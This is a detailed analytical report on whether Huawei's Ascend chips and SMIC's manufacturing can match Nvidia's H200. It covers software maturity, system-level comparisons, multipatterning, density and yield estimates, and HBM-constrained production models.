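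Which chip Meituan used is also uncertain. Cunningham infers a 910B or something similar, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than the 80 GB of an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that Chinese observers favour the 910C, partly because of signs that each die had 64 GB. The two accounts may describe the same hardware, because a 910C has two dies and 128 GB in total, and software that treats each die as a separate accelerator would show 64 GB for each. In either case, TSMC may have made many of the dies, so LongCat is weak evidence of what SMIC can make, though it is good evidence that Chinese engineers can now run a very large training cluster without Nvidia chips.

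DeepSeek's V4, released on 24 April 2026, is harder to classify. Its technical report names both Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为AI芯片来时的路*. Cunningham notes that Huawei has said Ascends were used in training but hasn't said at which stage. Huawei's role in inference is clearer. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that part of DeepSeek's public service has run on Huawei chips since the day V4 came out. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for inference but much too generous for training.

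The next step is pre-training on the Ascend 950, which DeepSeek reportedly plans to use as the main hardware for training its next model, V5, in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026; TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. A completed run would be strong evidence that Huawei had overcome the problems behind the R2 failure, particularly if DeepSeek published its utilization and failure rates.

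### CUDA, CANN and the design of the 950

Most of the difference between a chip's peak speed and its speed in use comes from software. To run a model, a chip needs a small program, called a kernel, for each kind of operation, such as multiplying two matrices or exchanging results with other chips. A poor kernel leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has a huge collection of well-tuned kernels and the compilers and libraries for writing new ones. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature.

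Better software can quickly make the same chip much faster. When V4 came out, the MI355X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, could run the larger version at only one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD's engineers then replaced slow substitute kernels with proper ones and got the model running in FP4. Shan and colleagues measured a more than hundredfold rise in throughput within 26 days, which put the chip ahead of the H200 in some settings. Software alone also gave Nvidia's B200 two-thirds more tokens for the same power in about six weeks.

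Huawei started from a better position than AMD. According to Shan and colleagues, CANN and CUDA were the only two platforms on which DeepSeek's V4 worked properly on the day of its release. For the earlier V3 and R1 models, CUDA was the only one. But V4 is a favourable case for Huawei, because DeepSeek designed it partly for inference on Ascend chips. In June 2026, Shan and colleagues said they had performance figures for Huawei's chips and planned to publish a like-for-like comparison with the H200, which would be the most direct test of working parity in inference.

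Huawei could close more of the gap as Chinese developers use its chips. CUDA became good partly because leading AI companies pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and found bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixed in its software or its next chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way from Chinese developers, who have a strong reason to tune their code for Ascend because they have few other chips. They also publish more of their work, which makes it easier for Huawei to learn from them.

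Huawei started releasing CANN as open-source software in August 2025. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek added Ascend support to several of its own tools, including its libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between chips. Shan and Patel already call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA and observes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Both assessments of the software could be right, since DeepSeek can write its own kernels, unlike most Ascend customers. A company with an unusual model and a small engineering team would probably get much less out of the same chip.

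Huawei also changed the chip. Earlier Ascends supported only SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers at once. This is efficient if the numbers are side by side in memory, but the programmer has to arrange them that way. The 950 also supports SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads"), the model CUDA uses. The programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the hardware runs many threads together, each of which can read from a different place in memory.

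SIMT is most useful for irregular work, such as looking up scattered entries in a large table. To help with such work, Huawei also cut the smallest block that the chip reads from memory from 512 bytes to 128, according to Tom's Hardware. When a program needs 100 bytes from a block, the chip now reads 28 unneeded bytes instead of 412. CUDA programs still have to be rewritten for an Ascend, but their structure can stay much the same. The 950 also has a separate engine for exchanging data with other chips, so its arithmetic cores can keep working during the exchange.

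### What the losses imply for the 960DT

No public test compares the 950DT with an H200, but Cunningham has modelled the 950DT against the GB300, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell. On paper, the GB300 has about five times the computing power and twice the memory bandwidth. In the model, it is eight to ten times as fast in training and 2.9 to 3.3 times as fast in inference. The modelled 950DT therefore does 50 to 63% as much training per unit of computing power as the GB300, and 61 to 69% as much inference per unit of memory bandwidth.

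If the 960DT had the same handicap against the H200, its paper figures would translate roughly as follows.

| Work | 960DT relative to H200 on paper | Share of potential achieved, relative to Nvidia | 960DT relative to H200 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (arithmetic) | 1.01 | 50–63% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Producing replies (memory bandwidth) | 2.00 | 61–69% | 1.2–1.4 |

The 960DT would beat the H200 at producing replies as soon as it launched, but would train at only a little over half the H200's speed. Inference with long prompts would fall in between, because reading the prompt depends on arithmetic speed. These figures are rough, since they carry over losses estimated by a model rather than measured in tests, and Huawei's software may be better by 2027. The GB300 also has advantages in inference that the H200 lacks, including FP4 and fast links across a whole rack, so these figures may understate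 the 960DT's performance relative to the H200.

The chips' electricity use is less of a disadvantage than their speeds suggest. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, and that the 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT.

### Other Chinese designers

Other Chinese chipmakers appear to be further than Huawei from matching the H200. The clearest public figures are for Hygon's K100, which a Chinese team used to train an image generator. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists each K100 as having 196 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 64 GB of memory and 896 GB/s of bandwidth. Its TPP is therefore 3,136, and both its TPP and its bandwidth are about a fifth of the H200's. The team trained on 224 K100s and needed a good deal of help from Sugon engineers, whose company supplied the servers.

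Cambricon, a larger competitor, shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, according to Cunningham. Its best chip, which McGuire rated below an A100, is further from the H200 than the 950 is. Alibaba, Moore Threads, Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin, Biren and Enflame also design AI chips, but no independent test seems to put any of theirs ahead of Huawei's. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested treating the other designers as negligible.

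Other Chinese companies' chips are useful for inference and small experiments. But a developer cannot easily combine them with Ascends in one large training run, because each company has its own software, number formats and links. Someone who wants to know when the first Chinese chip will match the H200 can still mostly ignore them. One of them could do unexpectedly well, but it would face the same limits on manufacturing and memory as Huawei's chips.

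### CloudMatrix against Nvidia's rack

Comparing whole systems may be more useful than comparing single chips, because developers use chips by the thousand. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. White House officials reportedly considered the two systems equal in performance.

CloudMatrix has more total computing power than Nvidia's rack. SemiAnalysis credits it with 300 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers, compared with 180 for Nvidia's. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates both systems lower. The table shows the range.

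| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit computing power (petaflops) | 230–300 | 162–180 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | about 550 | about 156 | 3.5 |
| Petaflops per kW | 0.42–0.55 | 1.04–1.15 | 0.4–0.5 |

The power figures are approximate. Cunningham estimates that about 42 CloudMatrix systems use 23 megawatts, or about 550 kilowatts each. The Nvidia figure is 72 times the 2.17 kilowatts that Shan and colleagues give for one B200, including its share of the data centre's overhead. By these figures, CloudMatrix uses 2 to 2.5 times as much electricity per operation. The comparison uses 16-bit numbers, which favours Huawei because only Blackwell runs faster with smaller formats.

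The H200 is a more relevant comparison here than Blackwell. CloudMatrix's 300 petaflops give it about as much computing power as 303 H200s, and it has as much memory bandwidth as 256. Each of its 384 chips therefore has about 79% of an H200's computing power and 67% of its bandwidth. In FP8, the whole system would have the computing power of only 152 H200s. Huawei's advantage is that all 384 chips share a fast network, while Nvidia usually sells the H200 in servers of eight, with much slower links between servers. Shan and colleagues found that even newer Nvidia chips in groups of eight reach their limits much earlier on DeepSeek V4 than the 72-chip rack does, because some of the model's traffic has to use the slower network.

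Huawei has published results for serving DeepSeek's R1 model on CloudMatrix. Tom's Hardware reported that the system read prompts at 4.45 tokens per second for every trillion operations per second of peak speed, and produced replies at 1.29. Huawei's researchers said this beat Nvidia's efficiency. But dividing by peak speed removes the 910C's main weakness from the comparison. It also favours a chip with a lot of memory bandwidth for its computing power, particularly for producing replies. The result is evidence that Huawei can keep its chips busy on a well-tuned inference job, but it does not mean that one 910C matches one Nvidia chip.

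### The larger SuperPoDs

Huawei's next systems are much larger. The full Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and should reach 16 exaflops in FP4. Five of Nvidia's planned NVL144 racks would reach 18 exaflops, according to Peddie in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*.

A network of that size also works differently from the fast networks in CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack, which are "non-blocking", meaning that every chip can send at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips and uses a hierarchy instead. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several switches and share the upper layers of the network with other traffic.

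If all 8,192 chips tried to send 1 TB/s to chips in other groups at once, the shared top layer would have to carry 8,192 TB/s. If it could carry only a quarter of that, each chip would get 0.25 TB/s, however fast its own link was. Huawei has not published the layer's actual capacity. Bandwidth also drops in Nvidia's design, from 900 GB/s inside the rack to 100 GB/s outside it, but the drop comes at a fixed place, so programmers can plan around it.

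Inference with mixture-of-experts models suits Huawei's design fairly well. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips makes up for the weakness of each chip, because each one stores and reads less. The chips have to exchange many tiny messages, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them. Reinforcement learning is also a good fit, because most of the time is spent generating answers with independent copies of a model, which hardly need to communicate.

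Pre-training is the hard case because the chips must repeatedly combine their results across the whole cluster, and all of them wait for the slowest. Larger clusters also fail more often. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a job on 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and a job on 50,000 would have one every 53 minutes. Doing the same work with half as many H200s would halve the number of failures. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to pre-train a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending mostly on utilization and failures. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days.

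McGuire doesn't dispute that Huawei can link its chips. He told ChinaTalk that when he worked on the question in government, analysts assumed China could combine weaker chips without losing any performance. Even with that generous assumption, he expected Huawei to fall further behind, because linking chips does not produce more of them. He argued that a 15,000-chip system gives China little advantage if Huawei can build only four such systems.

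## What process density and yield imply

The performance and cost of the chips Huawei can build depend on the factory that makes the logic dies. What matters most is the factory's yield (the share of dies that work) and density (the number of transistors that fit on a square millimetre of silicon). SMIC trails TSMC on both. A designer can make up for low density by using more silicon, but only if enough of that silicon works.

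### Printing fine lines without EUV

A factory prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. It then etches the pattern into the layer below. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. In one exposure, they can print parallel lines whose centres are about 80 nm apart, a distance called the pitch. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Kirin 9030 phone processor and found wires with a pitch of 32.5 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot buy, can print lines nearly that fine in one exposure.

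SMIC makes such wires by multipatterning. The basic version, self-aligned double patterning, halves the pitch in five steps:

1. Print a row of ridges in a temporary material, with a pitch of 80 nm.
2. Coat everything with a thin, even film.
3. Etch straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the ridges.
4. Dissolve the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
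5. Etch the layer below, using the walls as a stencil.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first walls as ridges for the second set. In SMIC's newest process, N+3, this turns ridges with a pitch of 128 nm into transistor fins with a pitch of 32 nm (fins are the upright strips of silicon that carry the current). Ahmad and Wagner found signs of quadruple patterning in the fins and the lowest layer of wires, and of double patterning in the next two layers. TSMC's N6, which has a similar density, needs only double patterning for its wires.

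The walls form unbroken parallel lines, which the factory has to cut in the right places to make a circuit. Each set of cuts needs another mask and exposure, and cuts too close together for one exposure have to go on separate masks. Every mask must line up with the pattern already on the wafer. The gaps between N+3's finest wires are about 10 nm wide, so a cut that lands 10 nm off reaches the neighbouring wire. Small errors in the ridges or the film also carry through to the wires, whose widths in N+3 vary between about 21.5 and 24 nm.

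Extra exposures also take machine time. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) counts more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's older N+2 process and conservatively assumes that one machine can expose 165 layers an hour. At that rate, a wafer needs about 22 minutes of exposure. Ten more exposures would add almost four minutes, plus time for the coating, etching, cleaning and measuring that go with each one.

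Making a 5 nm process without EUV would raise lithography costs by an estimated 55 to 60%. Lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the whole wafer would cost roughly a fifth more. A tipster quoted by Wccftech puts the increase at 50%. The lower figure, a fifth, doesn't include the dies that the extra steps ruin.

### How dense SMIC's processes are

Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. Density depends mainly on the size of a standard cell, the small block of transistors that designers repeat across the chip. In N+3 the transistor gates have a pitch of 57 nm and each cell is 228 nm high. For the next process, N+4, Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reach 54 nm and 198 nm:

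113.4 × (57 × 228) / (54 × 198) ≈ 137.8

The N+4 figure is therefore a projection from plausible dimensions, and nobody has measured it on a chip. The same arithmetic gives roughly 93 million for N+2.

| Process | Chips | Millions of transistors per mm² | Relative to N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | Ascend 910B and 910C dies made in China | about 93 | 0.82 |
| TSMC N6 | cheap phone processors | 107.7 | 0.95 |
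| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030; probably Ascend 950 and 960 | 113.4 | 1.00 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | probably Ascend 970 | 137.8 | 1.22 |
| TSMC 5 nm family | H200 | about 138 | 1.22 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | none announced | 163.6 | 1.44 |
| TSMC N3P | Rubin | 224 | 1.98 |

N+3 is about 18% less dense than the process used for the H200 and half as dense as the one used for Rubin. The H200's 4 nm process is a refinement of TSMC's N5, so it may be a few percent denser than the table shows. The figure for Rubin's process comes from Epoch AI. Ahmad and Wagner project that N+4 will be as dense as N5. If Huawei uses N+4 for the Ascend 970 in 2028, the chip's process will be about as dense as the one TSMC used for the H100 in 2022.

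SMIC's progress has been steady but slow. Its N+2 process appeared in phones in 2023 and N+3 in late 2025, a density gain of about 10% a year. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did, because two more layers of wires would probably need quadruple patterning. For N+5, SMIC would also have to move the power wires to the back of the wafer. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout.

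Observers disagree about whether N+3 is a 7 nm or a 5 nm process. Chen's *Kirin 9030* (2025) reposts a press report that calls it "5 nm-grade" and puts its density at about 125 million transistors per square millimetre. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as an improved 7 nm process that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner also call it a 7 nm process, in its third generation.

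Their measurement supports the 7 nm label, since it makes N+3 only 5% denser than N6, which TSMC developed from its own 7 nm process. SMIC has published no roadmap that would settle which label is right. In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026 and said that more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre was possible. N+3 arrived on time but is less dense than that.

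Density is also weak evidence of speed or power use. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 drew 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work on one watt. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better core design, so it exaggerates the difference between the factories. Even so, an AI chip made on N+3 may not run as fast as one made on N6.

### Die size and yield

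If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without any is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. Solving for D gives

D = −ln(0.70) / 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of exp(−8 × 0.26), or about 12%, and a 400 mm² die about 35%. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so these figures are estimates based on Epoch AI's assumed 70% yield.

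Real factories also save many faulty dies by switching off the bad cores, as Huawei appears to do with the 950. Nvidia enables only 132 of the 144 processor blocks on the H200's die. At 0.26 defects per cm², 37% of 400 mm² dies would have exactly one defect. If cores that can be switched off cover two-thirds of the die, and the chip can work with one core disabled, about 25% of all dies become usable, which raises the yield from 35% to 60% without any improvement in the factory.

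Even a die with no defects can run too slowly or use too much power, which engineers call parametric yield loss. Patel and colleagues considered this the more important unknown for SMIC in 2023.

### Two dies instead of one

The formula shows why Huawei would build the Ascend 950 from two dies of about 400 mm² each. The factory tests dies before packaging them, so a defect wastes 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800. The table shows how many chips one wafer would supply, before packaging losses and assuming every faulty die is discarded. Except for the 910C, the number of dies per wafer comes from a standard approximation that allows for waste at the edge. The last two columns use defect densities of about 0.14, which Patel and colleagues heard for N+2 in 2023, and half that, which they gave for TSMC's N5 and N6.

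| Chip | Logic dies | Dies per wafer | Chips per wafer at 0.26 defects/cm² | At 0.14 | At 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | two of 665 mm² | 78 | 7 | 15 | 24 |
| Ascend 950 | two of 400 mm² | 143 | 25 | 41 | 54 |
| H200-class chip on N+3 | two of 800 mm² | 65 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| H200-class chip on N+3 | four of 400 mm² | 143 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| H200 | one of 814 mm² | 63 | 8 | 20 | 36 |

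At the highest defect density, a wafer of 950s would have about 2.4 times the total computing power of a wafer of 910Cs, even though each 950 has a third less TPP. That ratio would fall as defect density falls, to about 1.5 at 0.07 defects per cm².

Phone processors are even easier to make. At 0.26 defects per cm², the same wafer would supply more than 300 working Kirin 9020s. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gives this as one reason SMIC devoted only a small part of its capacity to Ascend dies, since phone chips made better business sense.

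### Matching the H200 with more silicon

The H200 gets 15,832 TPP from 814 mm² of logic, or 19.4 TPP per square millimetre. The 950 gets 10, so an Ascend with the H200's processing power would need about 1,600 mm². The H200's process fits 1.2 times as many transistors per square millimetre, but the chip does 1.9 times as much arithmetic in the same area. The remaining factor of 1.6 must come from clock speed, core design and the share of the die used for arithmetic, some of which Huawei can improve without a better factory.

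If TSMC has 0.07 defects per cm², it gets about 36 H200 dies from each wafer. SMIC would get 13 to 20 equivalent chips from each wafer, depending on its defect density, with each chip made of four small dies. Huawei would therefore need 1.8 to 2.9 times as many wafers per chip. If each wafer also costs a fifth more, the silicon for one chip would cost roughly two to three and a half times as much.

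Huawei could probably afford that. TSMC wafers of this class sell for less than $20,000, so the logic die in an H200 costs at most about $560. Three and a half times that is just under $2,000, or about a tenth of the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. But SMIC's wafers may cost far more than TSMC's. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* says that the Ascend production line first made a profit when its yield reached nearly 40%. Yield should have mattered less if logic were such a small part of the cost. Either the silicon was expensive, or the yield figure included finished packages, which also contain expensive memory.

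Extra dies also cause losses in packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work. If each die or memory stack has a 98% chance of being attached correctly, a package with two logic dies and four memory stacks would work 89% of the time, and one with four logic dies and eight stacks 78%. A failure in the larger package also wastes twice as much good silicon and memory. Since HBM is scarce in China, the wasted memory may hurt Huawei more than the wasted logic.

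More silicon also uses more power, though Huawei can limit the increase by running it more slowly. A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, so cutting both by 10% reduces power by about 27% and speed by 10%. Huawei could therefore recover some of the efficiency it loses to SMIC's process by using a larger area of slower silicon, but this would take even more wafers.

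### Published estimates of SMIC's yields

The public estimates for Ascend chips come from news reports and banks. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) relays figures from Reuters. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) relays figures from the Financial Times, which Tsai and Li also used. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) includes an estimate by Vijay Rakesh of the bank Mizuho. Morgan Stanley's forecast comes from a snippet of a report that Zafar describes in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The last column shows the defect density that each yield would imply for a single 665 mm² die if no faulty dies were saved.

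| Estimate by | Chip | Date | Yield | Basis | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 910B | November 2024 | 50% | unnamed sources | 0.10 |
| Reuters | 910C | November 2024 | 20% | unnamed sources | 0.24 |
| Financial Times | Huawei's latest AI chips | early 2024 | 20% | industry sources | 0.24 |
| Financial Times | 910C | February 2025 | nearly 40% | industry sources | 0.14 |
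| Mizuho | 910C | May 2025 | about 30% | analyst's estimate | 0.18 |
| Morgan Stanley | 910B | end of 2025 | 30% | bank's forecast | 0.18 |
| Morgan Stanley | Ascend | 2027 | 70% | bank's forecast | 0.05 |

Some of the spread probably comes from different ways of counting. The 910C consists of two 910B dies, so SMIC's process could hardly have been much better for one than for the other. If half of the dies work and 80% of packages succeed, a factory that tests its dies before packaging them would get 40% of them into finished 910Cs. The chance that two untested dies and their package all work is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. The same factory could therefore account for both of Reuters' figures and the higher one in the Financial Times. The match may be a coincidence, but a yield percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

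The definition of a bad die matters as much. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses a Korean report about the 910B that translators interpreted in two ways. In one version, four out of five chips were unusable. In the other, four out of five had defects, but Huawei could still sell some of them with cores switched off. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives a similar yield for Cambricon, about 20%, and notes that the company might be able to sell some of the rejects as lesser products.

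A source in Huawei's supply chain who quoted a yield for "the 910C" might also have been describing a mix of TSMC and SMIC dies.

Few of the estimates rest on physical evidence, though a 2023 assessment by Patel and colleagues partly does. They rejected a claim then circulating that N+2's yield was only 10%. Besides the defect density they had heard from Chinese sources, they cited clean-looking cross-sections of the transistors and phones that performed much alike, which suggested that SMIC was not lowering its standards to pass more chips. Their figure of 0.14 defects per cm² would mean a 39% yield for a 910B die, almost the same as the Financial Times reported in 2025. But if SMIC had already reached that yield in 2023, the newspaper's figure of 20% for early 2024 would need another explanation, such as packaging losses.

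There seems to be no published 2026 yield for the 950, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In February, the investment commentator Dolphin Research expected poor yields on 7 nm-class chips to hold down SMIC's profit margins all year. TrendForce rated the older N+2 as China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process. In March, TechInsights doubted that N+3 was viable for large data-centre dies. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), which TechInsights published in May, suggests that smaller dies and advanced packaging, the approach Huawei has taken with the 950, could give reasonable yields and large volumes. The two judgements are compatible because only the first is about large dies.

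### How quickly yields improve

Factories usually find the worst sources of defects early, so yields rise quickly at first and then level off. If the Financial Times is right that SMIC's yield went from 20% to nearly 40% in a year, its defect density fell by about 43%. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies a fall of about 46% a year from the end of 2025 to 2027. SMIC would have to keep up its early pace for two more years and end with fewer defects than the 0.07 per cm² that Patel and colleagues gave for TSMC. That seems too optimistic if the forecast 70% yield counts only perfect dies, but it is more believable if the figure includes dies with some cores switched off or applies to smaller dies.

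Phone chips help SMIC learn because each wafer contains hundreds of small dies that engineers can test to locate problems. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023. Most of that experience probably comes from N+2, since N+3 reached phones only in late 2025.

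In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to need about two years to get from its first N+2 phone chip to large AI dies, similar to the gap Nvidia usually leaves. If the 950 uses N+3, Huawei put it into mass production only a few months after the first N+3 phone. That short gap would be another reason to prefer small dies. The 960DT should benefit from about another year of practice, but the 970 may have to start again on N+4.

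Patel and colleagues deliberately made their yield forecast for SMIC conservative, and wrote in 2025 that SMIC would very likely beat it. Even a modest gain in yield, such as from 30% to 40%, cuts the number of wafers needed for a given output by a quarter.

### Consequences for the two-year and ten-year estimates

SMIC's process does not rule out an H200-class chip by December 2027. Huawei can build one from four dies of the size it already uses. Two dies near the maximum size would be simpler to connect, but at 0.26 defects per cm² they would take three times as many wafers. Huawei expects to have the 960DT ready in early 2027, so it must believe it can make one of these designs work, at least in small numbers. If McGuire's two-year estimate holds for specification parity, delays in packaging, memory or testing are more likely to be the cause than insufficient transistor density.

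Density gives the ten-year estimate more support. Ahmad and Wagner project that N+5 will be only 1.44 times as dense as N+3, and they think conventional scaling becomes increasingly unattractive after that. McGuire is therefore right that SMIC's silicon will improve slowly unless China gets EUV machines or learns to stack logic. But Huawei could also use more silicon to make a chip two and a half to four times as good as the H200. If TPP per square millimetre rose in line with density, the chip would need 2,700 to 4,400 mm² of logic on N+5, or seven to eleven dies of the 950's size. At 0.14 defects per cm², a wafer would supply about 12 chips of the smaller version or 7 of the larger.

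A package like that would be expensive and hard to cool because it would contain three to five times as much logic as a 950, but it would not be unusually large for the late 2020s. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans packages with 9.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, though these areas include memory. If Huawei also closed the design gap with the H200, it would need only 1,700 to 2,700 mm² of logic. The low end of that range is only slightly more than the 960DT would need today. On this evidence, China could probably make a few much better chips well before 2035. Making millions of them would require far higher yields in both wafer fabrication and packaging.

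## What production and memory-supply models show

A single working Ascend 960DT could show that Huawei has matched the H200's specifications, but matching it in volume would take hundreds of thousands or millions of such chips. Huawei does not publish how many it makes, so outside researchers estimate how many the available silicon and memory could support.

### From wafers to computing power

The models generally work in four steps:

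1. Multiply the wafers SMIC devotes to Ascend chips by the dies on each wafer and by the yield, to get the number of working logic dies.
2. Divide by the number of dies in each chip, to get the number of chips the logic could support.
3. Divide the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the amount in each chip, to get the number the memory could support.
4. Take the smaller of the two numbers, subtract the packages that fail, and multiply by the performance of each chip.

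Most researchers give the result in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's processing power by that of an Nvidia H100. An H200 counts as one, and an Ascend 950 as about half.

To make a million 960DTs in a year, Huawei would need parts for 1.25 million if 80% of packages work. With four 400 mm² dies per chip and the higher defect density used earlier, one wafer supplies 13 chips, so Huawei would need about 8,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC will have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. The logic dies for a million H200-class chips would take about a tenth of that capacity.

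At 288 GB per chip, Huawei would need 360 million GB of memory. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an earlier report from the Institute for Progress, cites a forecast that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would produce 2.2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At 24 GB per stack, that is 53 million GB, or 15% of what Huawei would need.

### Epoch AI's count for 2026

The most detailed public model is Epoch AI's, which estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It matches each source of memory to the chip that can use it. The last two columns of the table convert the chips to H100-equivalents using their TPP.

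| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 326,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
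| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 866,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents, probably because it rates the 910C slightly higher. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and its average chip is between six and seven times as powerful. The figure rises to 6% if Huawei's output is at the top of Epoch's confidence interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

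None of these 1.5 million chips is in the H200's class, and half of them have slow memory. Foreign HBM accounts for about a third of the chips and 42% of the computing power. Without it, Huawei would make 990,000 chips, worth about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Some rows are less reliable than others. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The estimate for newly smuggled memory is the weakest. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the published revenue of two distributors suspected of smuggling, converted the excess to memory at an assumed $15 per GB, and assigned 80% of it to Huawei. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, but an error in it would not change the total much. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

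### Why HBM is the bottleneck

HBM starts as ordinary DRAM, the memory in computers and servers. The manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes through each wafer and fills them with copper so signals can pass between layers. It then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it to about 50 micrometres thick and cuts it into dies. Finally, it stacks eight or twelve dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps. A packaging company mounts the finished stack beside the logic die on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires.

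A fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If a stack of eight works only when every layer does, a yield of 25% means each layer succeeds about 84% of the time. Raising the success rate per layer to 96% would lift the yield to about 70%. At 84% per layer, a stack of twelve would have a yield of only about 12%. This is probably one reason Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to have 96 GB (four stacks of eight layers) instead of 144 GB (four stacks of twelve).

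Those two yields are close to the real ones. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts CXMT's yield on HBM3E, the type of memory in the H200, at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT needs roughly two to three and a half times as many wafers for each working stack. It still planned to start limited production by the end of December because its customers badly need memory. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing.

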